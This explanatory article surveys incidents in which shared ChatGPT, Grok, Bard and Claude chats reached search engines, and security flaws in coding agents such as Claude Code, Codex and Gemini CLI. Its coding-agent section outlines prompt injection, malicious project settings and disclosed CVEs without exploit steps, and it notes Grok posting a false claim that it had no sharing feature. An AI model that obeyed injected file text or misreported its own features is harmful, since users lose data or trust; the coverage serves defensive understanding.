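# Security incidents at AI developers: shared chats in search engines and code-execution flaws in coding agents

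## What are shared chat links and command-line coding agents?

A shared chat link is a web address that shows a copy of one conversation with an AI chatbot to anyone who has the address. A command-line coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project and runs commands on its user's computer. The user directs it by typing into a terminal, a text window that programmers use to operate a computer. Between 2023 and 2026, conversations that people had shared from OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard appeared in search engine results. During much of the same period, researchers found ways to make coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run an attacker's code.

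### The life of a shared chat

ChatGPT gained shared links on May 24, 2023, according to SlashGear's *How To Use ChatGPT Shared Links (And Why You Might Want To)*. Before that, people shared conversations through screenshots or an outside website. Now the user opens a conversation, presses Share, reviews a preview and copies a link.

A shared chat link opens a saved copy of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes a similar "snapshot" for Claude, which visitors can read without a Claude account but cannot continue.

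The products differ in what the copy includes. A shared ChatGPT conversation can include uploaded files and images. Anthropic leaves out attached files, although Forbes (2025) found shared chats in which Claude's replies quoted parts of them. OpenAI normally leaves out the sharer's name, but any name typed into the conversation remains. Sharing is more limited on workplace accounts. Links from a ChatGPT business workspace open only for its members, and people on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot make public links.

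Only the address protects the copy. Anthropic describes it as a long random string that nobody can guess. Web engineers call such an address a capability URL, because having it gives someone the ability to see the page. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison's guide for the web standards body W3C, contrasts this with the other common way to guard a page, in which the server first requires a password or similar token. The guide recommends at least 120 bits of randomness, which allows about 10^36 different addresses. A program trying a billion of them every second would need about 40 billion billion years to try them all, so a well-made link is very unlikely to be guessed.

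When someone opens a shared link, the server checks only the address, not a password or anything else about the visitor, so anyone who receives the link can open the chat and pass the link on. OpenAI offers no way to limit a link to named people or set an expiry date. The user can delete the link, but that shuts out every reader at once and doesn't remove copies that readers have already saved.

People also know to keep a password secret, but most software treats a web address as ordinary information. Tennison lists browser histories, server logs, link-shortening services and browser add-ons among the places where addresses end up. Several browsers also send the addresses their users open to a central server to check for fraud. Any of these can pass an address on to a search engine.

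Two studies show how other kinds of private link can expose information. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected about 6.1 million addresses that security scanners, text-sharing sites and a web archive had made public. Their software flagged 12,331 likely leaks, including 26 working password-reset links. When the researchers checked samples by hand, about one in eight flagged pages was a false alarm. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined links that companies had sent to customers by text message. They opened the links at least a year after the messages had arrived and found that at least 177 services showed personal information to anyone who opened the link.

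Neither team studied chatbots, and Danish and colleagues took their messages from websites that publish texts sent to throwaway phone numbers, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often shared chats leak. But the links both teams studied have the same weakness as shared chat links. Anyone who has the link can use it, and it keeps working long after the sender has forgotten it.

A leaked address can appear in search results only if a search engine indexes it, meaning adds it to the list of addresses it can show. The engine has usually crawled the page first, meaning its program has fetched the page to read it. But it can also index an address it knows only from links elsewhere, without having read the page. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that shared Claude chats showed up in Google in July 2026 although the site's rules kept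 Google's crawler out. According to Google, there is no central register of web pages. Its crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows, or from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners submit. Google does not crawl every page it discovers or index every page it crawls.

Google normally won't find a link sent to one friend, but it may find one posted on a public forum. Anthropic gave this explanation when Claude chats appeared on Google and Bing in September 2025. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports a spokesperson's statement that users had posted the links themselves.

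Website owners can try to stop either step. A robots.txt file asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages, and a noindex instruction on the page itself asks search engines not to list it. A crawler has to fetch a page to see its noindex instruction, so a robots.txt block can keep the crawler from seeing it, as Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* points out. Both are only requests. Anthropic notes that the major search engines honor noindex but that it cannot vouch for every crawler, and it advises users to "treat a public link as public." A login page gives firmer protection, since a crawler without an account cannot get past it.

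### One session with a coding agent

The most relevant agents here are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI (command-line interface). Google has since moved individual users of Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* lists June 18, 2026 as the cutoff date for those users, and business customers with a license keep their access.

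Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug in a program that someone else published. She downloads the project, a folder of files, and starts the agent inside it. The agent can then do much of what she would do herself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code navigating a project's code, editing several files and running commands to check the result.

Besides the program's source code, the folder may contain project configuration, which consists of settings files that everyone who downloads the project receives. Teams use these files to give every member the same tools. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, they can control when Codex must ask for approval and how tightly the computer restricts its commands. Google's *Trusted Folders* also lists hooks, which can intercept and change the agent's actions.

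Configuration can also specify MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect an agent to outside tools, such as a database or a browser, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Connecting to one can start a new program on the developer's machine. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

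These settings are a risk in a downloaded project because a stranger wrote them. The agents therefore use workspace trust, which means the user confirms once that a project folder is safe and the agent then applies the folder's settings. In Gemini CLI, this feature is off by default, according to Google's documentation. When it is on, a dialog lists the project's hooks, MCP servers and other items. If the user declines to trust the folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and connects to no MCP servers. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads project configuration only when the user trusts the project. Workspace trust protects the user only if the agent waits for the user's answer before acting on the settings.

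The developer then describes the bug. The agent reads some files, changes a few lines and proposes a command, perhaps one that runs the project's tests. Before running the command, the agent may ask the developer for permission with an approval prompt. In Claude Code, this prompt shows what the agent is about to do and lists the possible answers. The developer can approve the command once or allow it from then on.

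How often an agent asks for permission depends on the product. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a usual setup in which Codex runs commands in the project folder without asking, but inside a sandbox. The operating system keeps those commands from changing files elsewhere or reaching the network, and Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond those limits.

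Anthropic has also moved away from asking users to approve the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were approving them by reflex. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Most of the flaws in the agents date from the period when users were still expected to review those actions themselves.

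Once the user approves a command, it runs with the user's own permissions, just as if the user had typed it. Anthropic warns that, without a sandbox, an approved command "can still write anywhere your user account can."

A developer's machine holds source code, often unpublished. It usually also holds keys to the cloud accounts on which an employer runs its services, and access tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program log in without a password to sites such as GitHub, where developers store and share code. The machine may also hold the agent's key to the AI company's service. Check Point, a security company, found that someone with a stolen Anthropic key could reach files belonging to a whole team and run up charges on the team's account.

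### What researchers call these flaws

Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's machine. Security specialists treat it as one of the worst outcomes because the code can do whatever the user's account can do. The word "remote" is slightly misleading here, since the attacker often never connects to the developer's computer and only has to leave something in a project and wait for somebody to open it.

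One way to attack a coding agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that an AI system reads and the system treats it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it can mistake the file's contents for the request. An attacker doesn't need prompt injection if a settings file can start a program directly.

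Agents also run in build pipelines, also called CI/CD, which are sets of automated jobs that test and publish software and often hold secret keys. An agent there might review code that strangers have submitted, with no one present to answer a trust dialog. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI trusted the folder automatically in that situation, according to Google's security notice as reproduced by Mondoo, another security company. In August 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in all three companies' agents when they run in such jobs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

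A reported flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry with a public number in a shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many entries also have a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that analysts compute from properties such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw and what they would gain. Descriptions of a flaw's severity don't always match its score. Check Point described two flaws it found in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, as critical. The security blog post *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) gives their scores as 8.7 and 5.3, both below the 9.0 required for a "critical" rating.

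Check Point reported these flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after the maker fixes it or an agreed period ends. Anthropic fixed all the reported flaws before they became public.

The largest difference between the two kinds of incident is that strangers could read real people's shared chats, while most of the flaws in coding agents came to light because researchers went looking for them and told the makers. Some of the Claude conversations that surfaced in July 2026 reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). A high CVSS score for a coding-agent flaw describes what an attacker could have done and is not evidence that anyone did it.

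The table lists the main incidents from August 2025 on. Bard's shared chats had appeared in search results in 2023. *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* (Tom's Guide) covers the ChatGPT case, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) covers the most recent agent flaw.

| Date | Product | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ChatGPT | Google briefly indexed shared chats; OpenAI withdrew the feature responsible | Tom's Guide |
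| By September 2025 | Grok | Shared chats became public | Forbes |
| September 2025 | Claude | Shared chats appeared on Google and Bing | MediaPost |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Researchers published flaws that let project configuration run commands and expose keys | Check Point |
| July 2026 | Claude | Shared chats appeared on Google again | Nolan |
| August 2026 | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Researchers reported flaws in agents running in automated jobs | eSecurity Planet |
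| September 2026 | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | Researchers disclosed a way to swap an approved add-on for malicious code | Constantin |

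## How did shared ChatGPT and Grok chats reach search engines?

Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, had the same problem before ChatGPT and Grok. In September 2023 Gagan Ghotra, a search-ranking consultant, noticed that Google Search was listing conversations Bard users had shared. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) followed the case over three days. On September 26 Google's search team wrote on X that it didn't intend to list shared chats and was working on blocking them. The next morning Google was showing twice as many as the day before. It had also picked some as featured snippets, the answers it displays above the ordinary results. Later that day the Bard team blocked crawlers with robots.txt, and by September 28 the chats had disappeared from the results.

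Bard's sharing option had offered to "let anyone with the link see what you've selected." In *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) attributed the leak to shared pages that didn't set noindex correctly, which he thought was a mistake rather than a design decision. Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team said Google had indexed only the shared chats that people had also linked to from public pages such as blogs and forums.

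A Google researcher pointed out that all the affected users had chosen to share. Ghotra replied that most people, including him, thought sharing meant showing a chat to a friend or colleague who had the link, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI ran into the same misunderstanding two years later, even though it had asked users for permission.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" checkbox

OpenAI added a checkbox to ChatGPT's sharing window so that users could choose to make a conversation searchable. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* dates the option to earlier in 2025. OpenAI never formally announced it, and Goodwin, in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, found little sign that the company had promoted it.

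Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, includes a screenshot of ChatGPT's sharing window, titled "Public link created." It had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable," which was unticked by default. The line under the label, "Allows it to be shown in web searches," was in a small grey font, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines*. The new link and a button to copy it were below the checkbox.

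The link already existed when the user saw the checkbox. Users could copy it and send it to a friend without ticking the box, so everyone who ticked it took a step that sharing didn't require.

On July 30, 2025, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a Google search for the part of the address common to all shared ChatGPT links returned nearly 4,500 conversations. Many contained nothing personal, but in others people wrote about addiction, physical abuse or mental illness, and some gave their names and locations. The article noted that shared links stayed out of search unless users chose to make them discoverable. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to the magazine.

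OpenAI at first defended the design, saying it considered the labeling "sufficiently clear," according to Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. But on July 31, one day after the article, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced on X that OpenAI was removing the option. He called it a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and said OpenAI was ending it because it gave "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to." OpenAI disabled the feature on the morning of Friday, August 1, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

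As far as anyone has shown, the checkbox worked as OpenAI had designed it, and a chat became searchable when its user ticked the box. Stuckey didn't report a malfunction. In Bard's case, by contrast, Google had left out a protection it meant to have. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that people who ticked the box knew what they were agreeing to.

Removing the checkbox did not remove the pages that search engines had already listed. According to a search-marketing firm's account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI added noindex to the shared pages and asked Google to remove them, after which tens of thousands of links dropped out of the results. SEOJuice, which sells search-marketing tools, says this work began within about 36 hours of the first public reports. It also claims that Bing still showed roughly a million shared pages a week later because OpenAI had not used Bing's own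 system for site owners. SEOJuice is a weak source, and that figure is uncorroborated. But each search engine keeps its own index, so a cleanup at Google wouldn't by itself remove the pages from the others.

OpenAI kept the share links themselves. Its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, updated since, does not mention search engines. According to OpenAI, deleting a conversation also deletes its shared link, although Search Engine Journal had warned users that the link would still work.

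### Why a clear opt-in still misled people

Many people had no sympathy for the users. In *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, one commenter wrote in capitals that users had chosen to share the chats publicly. Another pointed out that the box was neither hidden nor ticked in advance. Both are right about the design, since OpenAI presented the option separately, left it off by default and mentioned web searches in the text.

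Willison had read similar comments but still thought the confusion was warranted. He objected first to the wording. Few people outside the software business use the word "discoverable". The line about web searches is better, but it only helps readers who already know how unlisted links and search indexes work, and who realize that "web searches" means search engines such as Google and Bing, not the search box inside ChatGPT.

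His other objections would apply however well the option was worded. People who use software look for the shortest way to what they want, and many have learned to accept any prompt that appears. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so a user might also reasonably conclude that the box meant something else.

Some users probably thought that ticking the box would help a friend find or open the chat. Morris mentions the concern that people had made chats discoverable just so they could forward them, and TechRadar reports that many users thought nobody could find the link unless they shared it themselves.

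Willison doubted that a plainer label would have fixed the problem. He pointed to Meta AI, where people published embarrassing chats to the app's public feed even though the "Post to feed" button came with a clear explanation that anyone would be able to see the conversation. The comparison is imperfect because he took his screenshot after the first complaints about Meta, and he noted that the company might have reworded the button by then.

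ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Morris. If one in 7,000 of them had ticked the box by mistake once, that would have exposed 100,000 conversations. No label is likely to get the error rate much below that, which is a good argument for leaving out an option that few people want and that can do lasting damage to those who choose it by accident. Willison came to the same view and thought OpenAI was right to remove the option.

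No one knows how many of the indexed chats were made public by mistake, and no reporter seems to have surveyed the people who ticked the box. The evidence is mostly in the conversations. Some users described their own trauma with identifying details, and it is hard to believe they would knowingly publish that. Other chats are weaker evidence of a mistake. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* found many people asking ChatGPT to write LinkedIn posts, and some of them may not have minded an audience.

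### Grok's share button

Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok users no such choice. Pressing Grok's share button created a web address for the conversation, which search engines could list. TechRadar's *Your Grok chats are now appearing in Google search* attributes the problem to a missing noindex instruction on the shared pages. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that xAI gave users no notice either.

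Forbes first reported the exposure in August 2025, when it counted more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results. It also reported that the shared pages exposed files users had uploaded. The conversations appeared on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and Nolan says they included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Two users Forbes contacted had not known that their chats were public.

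It isn't clear how the search engines found so many addresses. Krawczyk said that in Bard's case, people had posted the links in public. That may account for some of the Grok chats, but it doesn't easily explain the case of Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He told Forbes he was surprised that Google had indexed chats he had shared with his team "despite no warnings of it," according to eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025).

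If Lambert's team kept those links private, search engines must have found them some other way. Nolan writes that Grok automatically published the links on its website. This could mean that xAI put them in a list or sitemap that crawlers could follow, which would help explain how search engines found them. It could also mean only that the shared pages were hosted there, as they had to be. xAI does not appear to have said which.

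The company had earlier warnings, as users had been pointing out Grok chats in Google since at least January, according to PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations*. At the beginning of August, while OpenAI was dealing with its own exposed chats, Grok posted on X that it had no such sharing feature. A chatbot's generated posts about its own software can easily be wrong, but Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). PC Gamer later found shared Grok chats dated August 10, nine days after the post.

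Grok chats were visible in Google while OpenAI was removing shared ChatGPT chats from search results. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), an investigation into the ChatGPT leak, mentions the Grok chats in passing and describes them as disappearing quickly. Forbes still found hundreds of thousands of them later that month, so the removals either missed most of the chats or didn't last.

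xAI does not seem to have responded publicly. Its representatives did not immediately reply to Nolan's request for comment, and the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* says only that the broadcaster had approached X. In July 2026, Nolan wrote that Grok had had the same problem in the past, but she did not describe any fix. Whether and when xAI added a warning or a noindex instruction remains unknown.

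The three products compare as follows.

| | Bard (2023) | ChatGPT (2025) | Grok (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user chose | To create a public link | To create a public link, then to tick a box for search engines | To press the share button |
| What the user was told | Anyone with the link could see the selected text | The box "allows it to be shown in web searches" | No warning that the chat could become public |
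| Attachments | No reports of exposed uploads; users could not share chats that used the Gmail, Docs or Drive integrations | Shared chats can include uploaded files and images, under OpenAI's current rules | Uploaded files exposed, according to Forbes |
| What the developer did | Blocked crawlers on September 27, 2023; the chats left Google's results by the next day | Announced the option's removal on July 31, 2025, and had search results taken down | No announced fix |

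Of ChatGPT, Bard and Grok, ChatGPT had the most careful design in principle, because only OpenAI let users decide separately whether a shared chat could appear in search results. Google and OpenAI both acted within about two days of the problem becoming public.

### What the different counts measure

Published figures for the exposed ChatGPT conversations run from about 4,500 to SEOJuice's million. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

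Fast Company counted the results of one Google search and warned that the count was probably incomplete. The search used Google's "site:" operator, which limits results to one website or part of it. Google's guide *How To Use the Site Search Operator* cautions site owners who want to count pages that such a search doesn't necessarily return every indexed page. Owners of bigger sites shouldn't expect to see all of theirs. Search Engine Journal gives an example from a Google video, in which a site owner had checked that all 180 of their pages were indexed but found only 28 in the results.

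Google also displays an estimate of the total number of results, which can be too high or too low, according to *Using site*, a post on Google's help forum. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Site Command Not A Great Estimate* (2014) found the method workable for small sites but potentially very misleading for large ones whose pages keep changing. A chatbot's shared pages are an especially bad case because there are so many of them and users constantly create and delete them.

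The figure of nearly 100,000 is a different kind of figure because it comes from copies of the conversations, which can be counted exactly. A researcher used a program to copy the chats from the web, and 404 Media examined the collection. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, OpenAI did not dispute the number when 404 Media asked about it. It is the best available figure for how many ChatGPT chats Google had indexed, though the researcher may have missed some.

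News coverage gradually shifted from the smaller count of conversations to the larger. Nolan reported more than 4,500 in August 2025 and almost 100,000 in July 2026, which might make it look as though the leak had grown. CPO Magazine credited Fast Company with finding over 100,000, but that number does not appear in Fast Company's article.

Digital Digging reported that nearly 50,000 shared chats disappeared from Google's index in one day of OpenAI's cleanup. The total could still be 100,000 if the removal took longer than a day, or if the scraped collection included chats that Google had already dropped.

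Other totals count chats saved in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web page copies that can include pages no search engine lists. Digital Digging found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations there, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* gives a count for several chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025), a data set of conversations from five chatbot platforms, relies on the archive to find shared links because following every social network where people post them would be too much work.

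Counts of chats that searches can find are easy to confuse with counts of chats in the archive. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) cited Digital Digging and reported that more than 100,000 conversations could still be reached through internet searches. But Digital Digging had written that those chats were no longer visible to Google and that the surviving copies were in the archive.

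An archived copy of a chat doesn't show that the user ticked OpenAI's checkbox, either. *Incident 1186* (AI Incident Database, 2025) notes that the archive had saved many of the "discoverable" chats by June 2024. If Search Engine Journal is right that the checkbox arrived in 2025, the people who shared those chats had only created a link.

The two main figures for Grok both come from Google searches. Forbes counted more than 370,000 conversations, while the BBC found nearly 300,000 in the same period. Google may have removed some chats between the two searches, but the gap could also be ordinary error in Google's estimates. Nobody appears to have published a scraped collection of Grok chats that would settle the count.

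The Grok total also includes conversations that people may have wanted Google to list. PC Gamer and Nolan both cite Forbes's finding that marketers were discussing how to create and share Grok chats that mentioned their products, because the chats would show up in search results. Nobody has estimated how many of the 370,000 chats were created for this purpose.

Even so, Google seems to have listed at least three times as many Grok chats as ChatGPT chats, although ChatGPT had far more users. The checkbox probably explains much of the difference. However poorly people understood it, it kept most shared ChatGPT conversations out of search, whereas search engines could index every shared Grok conversation from the start.

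## Why did shared Claude chats appear in search results twice?

Google listed hundreds of shared Claude chats in September 2025 and hundreds more in July 2026. Anthropic had tried to keep these chats out of search engines, which xAI apparently had not done for Grok. Anthropic used its robots.txt file to request that crawlers not visit the pages, but a search engine can still list an address it finds elsewhere.

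### September 2025

Google estimated that it had indexed just under 600 shared Claude conversations, Martin (2025) reported in the Forbes article *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*. Some had probably been meant for an audience. Anthropic's staff had asked Claude for apps, games and a "comedy Anthropic office simulator." Other chats came from people using Claude for work and revealed colleagues' names and email addresses. Several identified the user by name or through details in the prompt.

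Anthropic spokesman Gabby Curtis told Forbes that search engines showed these chats only because users had posted the links online. Curtis said that Anthropic gave search engines no directory or sitemap of shared chats and that it would "actively block them from crawling our site." Martin then spoke to a user who could be identified from their chat, which was about their work. The user said they had not posted it anywhere online.

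According to Martin, Anthropic had not warned users that shared conversations could become public. The chats disappeared from Google on Monday, September 8, the day the article came out. MediaPost notes that Google removes pages on its own initiative only in limited circumstances, and Futurism (2026) credits Anthropic with the removal.

### July 2026

On the weekend of July 25 and 26, 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude found that a Google search limited to Claude's shared-chat pages returned many conversations. There were more than 200 across at least 25 pages of results, according to a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. Some were only weeks old, so Google had added new chats since the 2025 cleanup.

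It is unclear how many shared Claude chats appeared in search results. The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* says Reddit users found thousands, but gives no exact count. WIRED saw "about 612 results" on Bing, but such estimates are as unreliable as those for ChatGPT and Grok. In August, the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Think before you link* (2026) that the number of affected users was still unknown.

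WIRED found chats in which people asked which political party to join and whether lawyers in Kansas must report their own ethical violations. Other chats contained résumés with contact details, according to the BBC, and a draft of an unpublished company blog post about cloud security. Nolan describes a chat labelled as shared by Anthropic in which Claude wrote explicit content that Anthropic's policy forbids.

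Some of the exposed material was much more sensitive. TechCrunch found files containing the names and phone numbers of primary-school-aged children, according to Search Engine Journal. *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026) describes clinical trial records with patients' full names and treatment dates, and a database that appeared to hold apartment access codes. People on Reddit and X also reported exposed Social Security numbers. Mishcon de Reya cautions that nobody has independently verified some of the claims about sensitive data.

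Google was also listing Artifacts, which are documents, small apps and other files that people make in Claude. A user publishes an Artifact separately from the chat that produced it, and it gets its own web address. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* mentions business plans and a document opposing the closure of a Miami city agency. Schneier on Security's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026) lists an AI therapy app and a dashboard apparently built to analyze medical billing.

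The chats disappeared from Google quickly. The BBC says they were gone over the weekend, while Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) cites a ZDNet report that some were still there on Monday morning and says they were gone by that afternoon. They stayed visible longer on Bing and Brave, according to The Decoder.

The Artifacts stayed in search results longer than the chats. Axios could still find Artifacts on Google on Monday afternoon, when it could no longer find chats, and Mishcon de Reya still got a list of them on August 19. Nolan found that many of the chats still opened for anyone who had the address, even after they had left the search results.

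### How Google can list a page it has not read

Website owners use robots.txt mainly to stop crawlers from overloading their sites. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* states that the file "is not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google." Suppose a Claude user shares a chat and someone posts the link on a public forum. Google can then list the chat as follows:

1. Google's crawler reads the forum page and finds the chat's address in the link.
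2. The crawler checks the robots.txt file on Claude's site, which asks it not to fetch shared chats.
3. The crawler obeys and doesn't open the chat, so it never sees a noindex instruction on that page.
4. Google still knows that the address exists, and it can list the address together with the words the forum used for the link.

At Google, a robots.txt block makes noindex useless. Martin Splitt of Google calls combining the two a common mistake, Search Engine Journal reports.

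There are four possible combinations:

| Does robots.txt block the page? | Does the page carry noindex? | What Google's crawler does | What can appear in Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Reads the page | The page, with a description drawn from its text |
| No | Yes | Reads the page and finds the noindex | Nothing, once the crawler has visited |
| Yes | No | Stays away | The address, if another page links to it, but no description |
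| Yes | Yes | Stays away and never sees the noindex | The address, if another page links to it, but no description |

Only the second combination reliably keeps a page out of the results, and it requires the site owner to let the crawler access the page. It can also be slow to take effect on pages Google has already listed. Google warns that its crawler may take months to return to a page.

Google plays down the chance that people will come across a blocked page. Google's *Unblock a page blocked by robots.txt* says one is unlikely to appear in results at all. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Indexes Blocked Web Pages*, John Mueller of Google says that Google has little to index if its crawler can't read a page. The addresses of blocked pages may therefore turn up when someone searches that one site, but "the average user won't see them."

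That fits how people found the Claude chats. If Google obeyed the block, it had no text from the conversations to match against a search. Someone who searched Google for a patient's name would probably not have found a chat that mentioned the patient, unless the name was in the text of a link. So the block probably gave people some protection until Reddit users explained how to list the chats. After that, anyone could get the addresses from Google and open them one by one.

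Artifacts had less protection. The Decoder reports that people could search Claude's site for a word and get many Artifacts back. An Artifact about a company or person could therefore turn up when someone searched for that name.

### Conflicting reports about the noindex instruction

WIRED checked an Internet Archive copy of Claude's robots.txt file and found that the block on shared chats dated back to at least September 2025, which supports what Curtis had told Forbes. It is less certain whether the pages also carried noindex.

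WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the exposed chats and reported that the tag was still missing after the chats had disappeared from Google's results. The Decoder also reported that the tag was apparently missing.

On July 27, Search Engine Journal checked a shared chat and found a noindex instruction in the page's header, which is information that a server sends with a page and that a browser doesn't normally display. The header's value was "none", which Google treats as noindex plus a request not to follow the page's links. The publication got the same header when it made its request look like one from Google's crawler. Daniel J. Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same combination of block and noindex a day earlier.

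WIRED may have looked for the tag only in the page's own code, which would not show an instruction in the header. This is a guess, and WIRED's article mentions both forms, which counts against it. Anthropic may instead have added the header between WIRED's check and the others, but this seems less likely because Glover reported the header on Sunday, and WIRED still said the tag was missing when it published after the weekend.

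The disagreement doesn't change the explanation for why Google listed the chats, because with the block in place, Google would have treated a page the same way with or without noindex.

Search Engine Journal could not tell whether the noindex header was there before that weekend, and the timing affects how one judges Anthropic. If the header was there all along, Anthropic had given the right instruction and then stopped Google from reading it. That would be an easy mistake to make, especially since Bing's documentation, according to WIRED, recommends using noindex on individual pages in addition to robots.txt, which is the combination Google warns against. If Anthropic added the header only that weekend, it did so more than ten months after the Forbes article, and put it where Google couldn't see it.

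Anthropic had set different rules for Artifacts. Its robots.txt file did not block them, so search engines could read them. Search Engine Journal didn't check whether they carried noindex. Google was still listing Artifacts more than three weeks later, which suggests that many lacked noindex, although Google may also have been slow to revisit them.

Anthropic also seems to have told users different things about Artifacts and chats. Ancell quoted users who said that anyone publishing an Artifact had to acknowledge that it would be open to the whole internet and "potentially visible in search engine results." For chats, the BBC found only the phrase "anyone with the link" and no mention of search engines. Anthropic may have thought of Artifacts as ordinary web pages and chats as unlisted ones. If so, Google listed the Artifacts under rules Anthropic had chosen, and only the chats appeared in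 search results despite a protection against it.

### What public posting of links explains

Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July 2026 as it had the year before. It said in a statement to several news outlets that it doesn't share chat directories or sitemaps with search engines and that nobody can guess or find a link unless a user passes it on. It added that a shared conversation is public and that outside services may archive it. Anthropic had also mentioned its block on crawlers in 2025 but didn't in 2026, though the block was still in place. According to Futurism, Anthropic's position was that the system was working as intended.

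Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said both times that search engines don't control which pages are public. In 2026 Adriance added that several search engines had indexed the chats and that Google lets site owners control crawling and indexing, saying "we always respect those directives." Google also told Android Authority that people might have posted the links on social media or forums, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's account of how the links could have become public.

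Public posting of the links explains much of why shared Claude chats appeared in search results. Nobody could have guessed the addresses, so the search engines must have found them somewhere. If Anthropic had published a list, far more than a few hundred chats would probably have turned up, as happened with Grok. Links on public pages would also explain why the chats appeared on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo as well as Google. Some people clearly had reason to post their links, including Anthropic staff showing off what Claude could do.

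The explanation fits Artifacts even better. Ancell points to outside websites that display large numbers of them, where crawlers could collect their addresses. Anthropic also gives users code for embedding a published Artifact in another website, which may lead crawlers to it.

The explanation fits less well with the account of a user who told Forbes that they had not posted their chat. Someone who received the link may have posted it without telling them. The address could also have leaked through a browser add-on or another route described in Tennison's guide to such links. Either way, Anthropic overstated its claim if it meant that users themselves had posted every link. It told TechCrunch that search engines won't index links sent in private messages, but a user can't control what a recipient does with the link.

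Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* criticizes WIRED for not making clear whether the chats reached search engines because of Anthropic's actions or users' actions. The other coverage doesn't answer this question either. A reporter could test Anthropic's account by looking for public pages that linked to a sample of the chats, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

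Even if users did post every link, that explains only how Google learned the addresses. Google could still have kept the chats out of its results if it had been able to read a noindex instruction on them. Google says it drops a page with that instruction "regardless of whether other sites link to it." Anthropic's rules for crawlers were therefore a cause of both exposures.

Google's statement also leaves out that listing addresses it hasn't read is Google's own policy, which a site owner might not expect. Its crawler did stay away, as the block required. Still, Google describes the policy in its public documentation, and after September 2025 Anthropic had seen the result on its own site.

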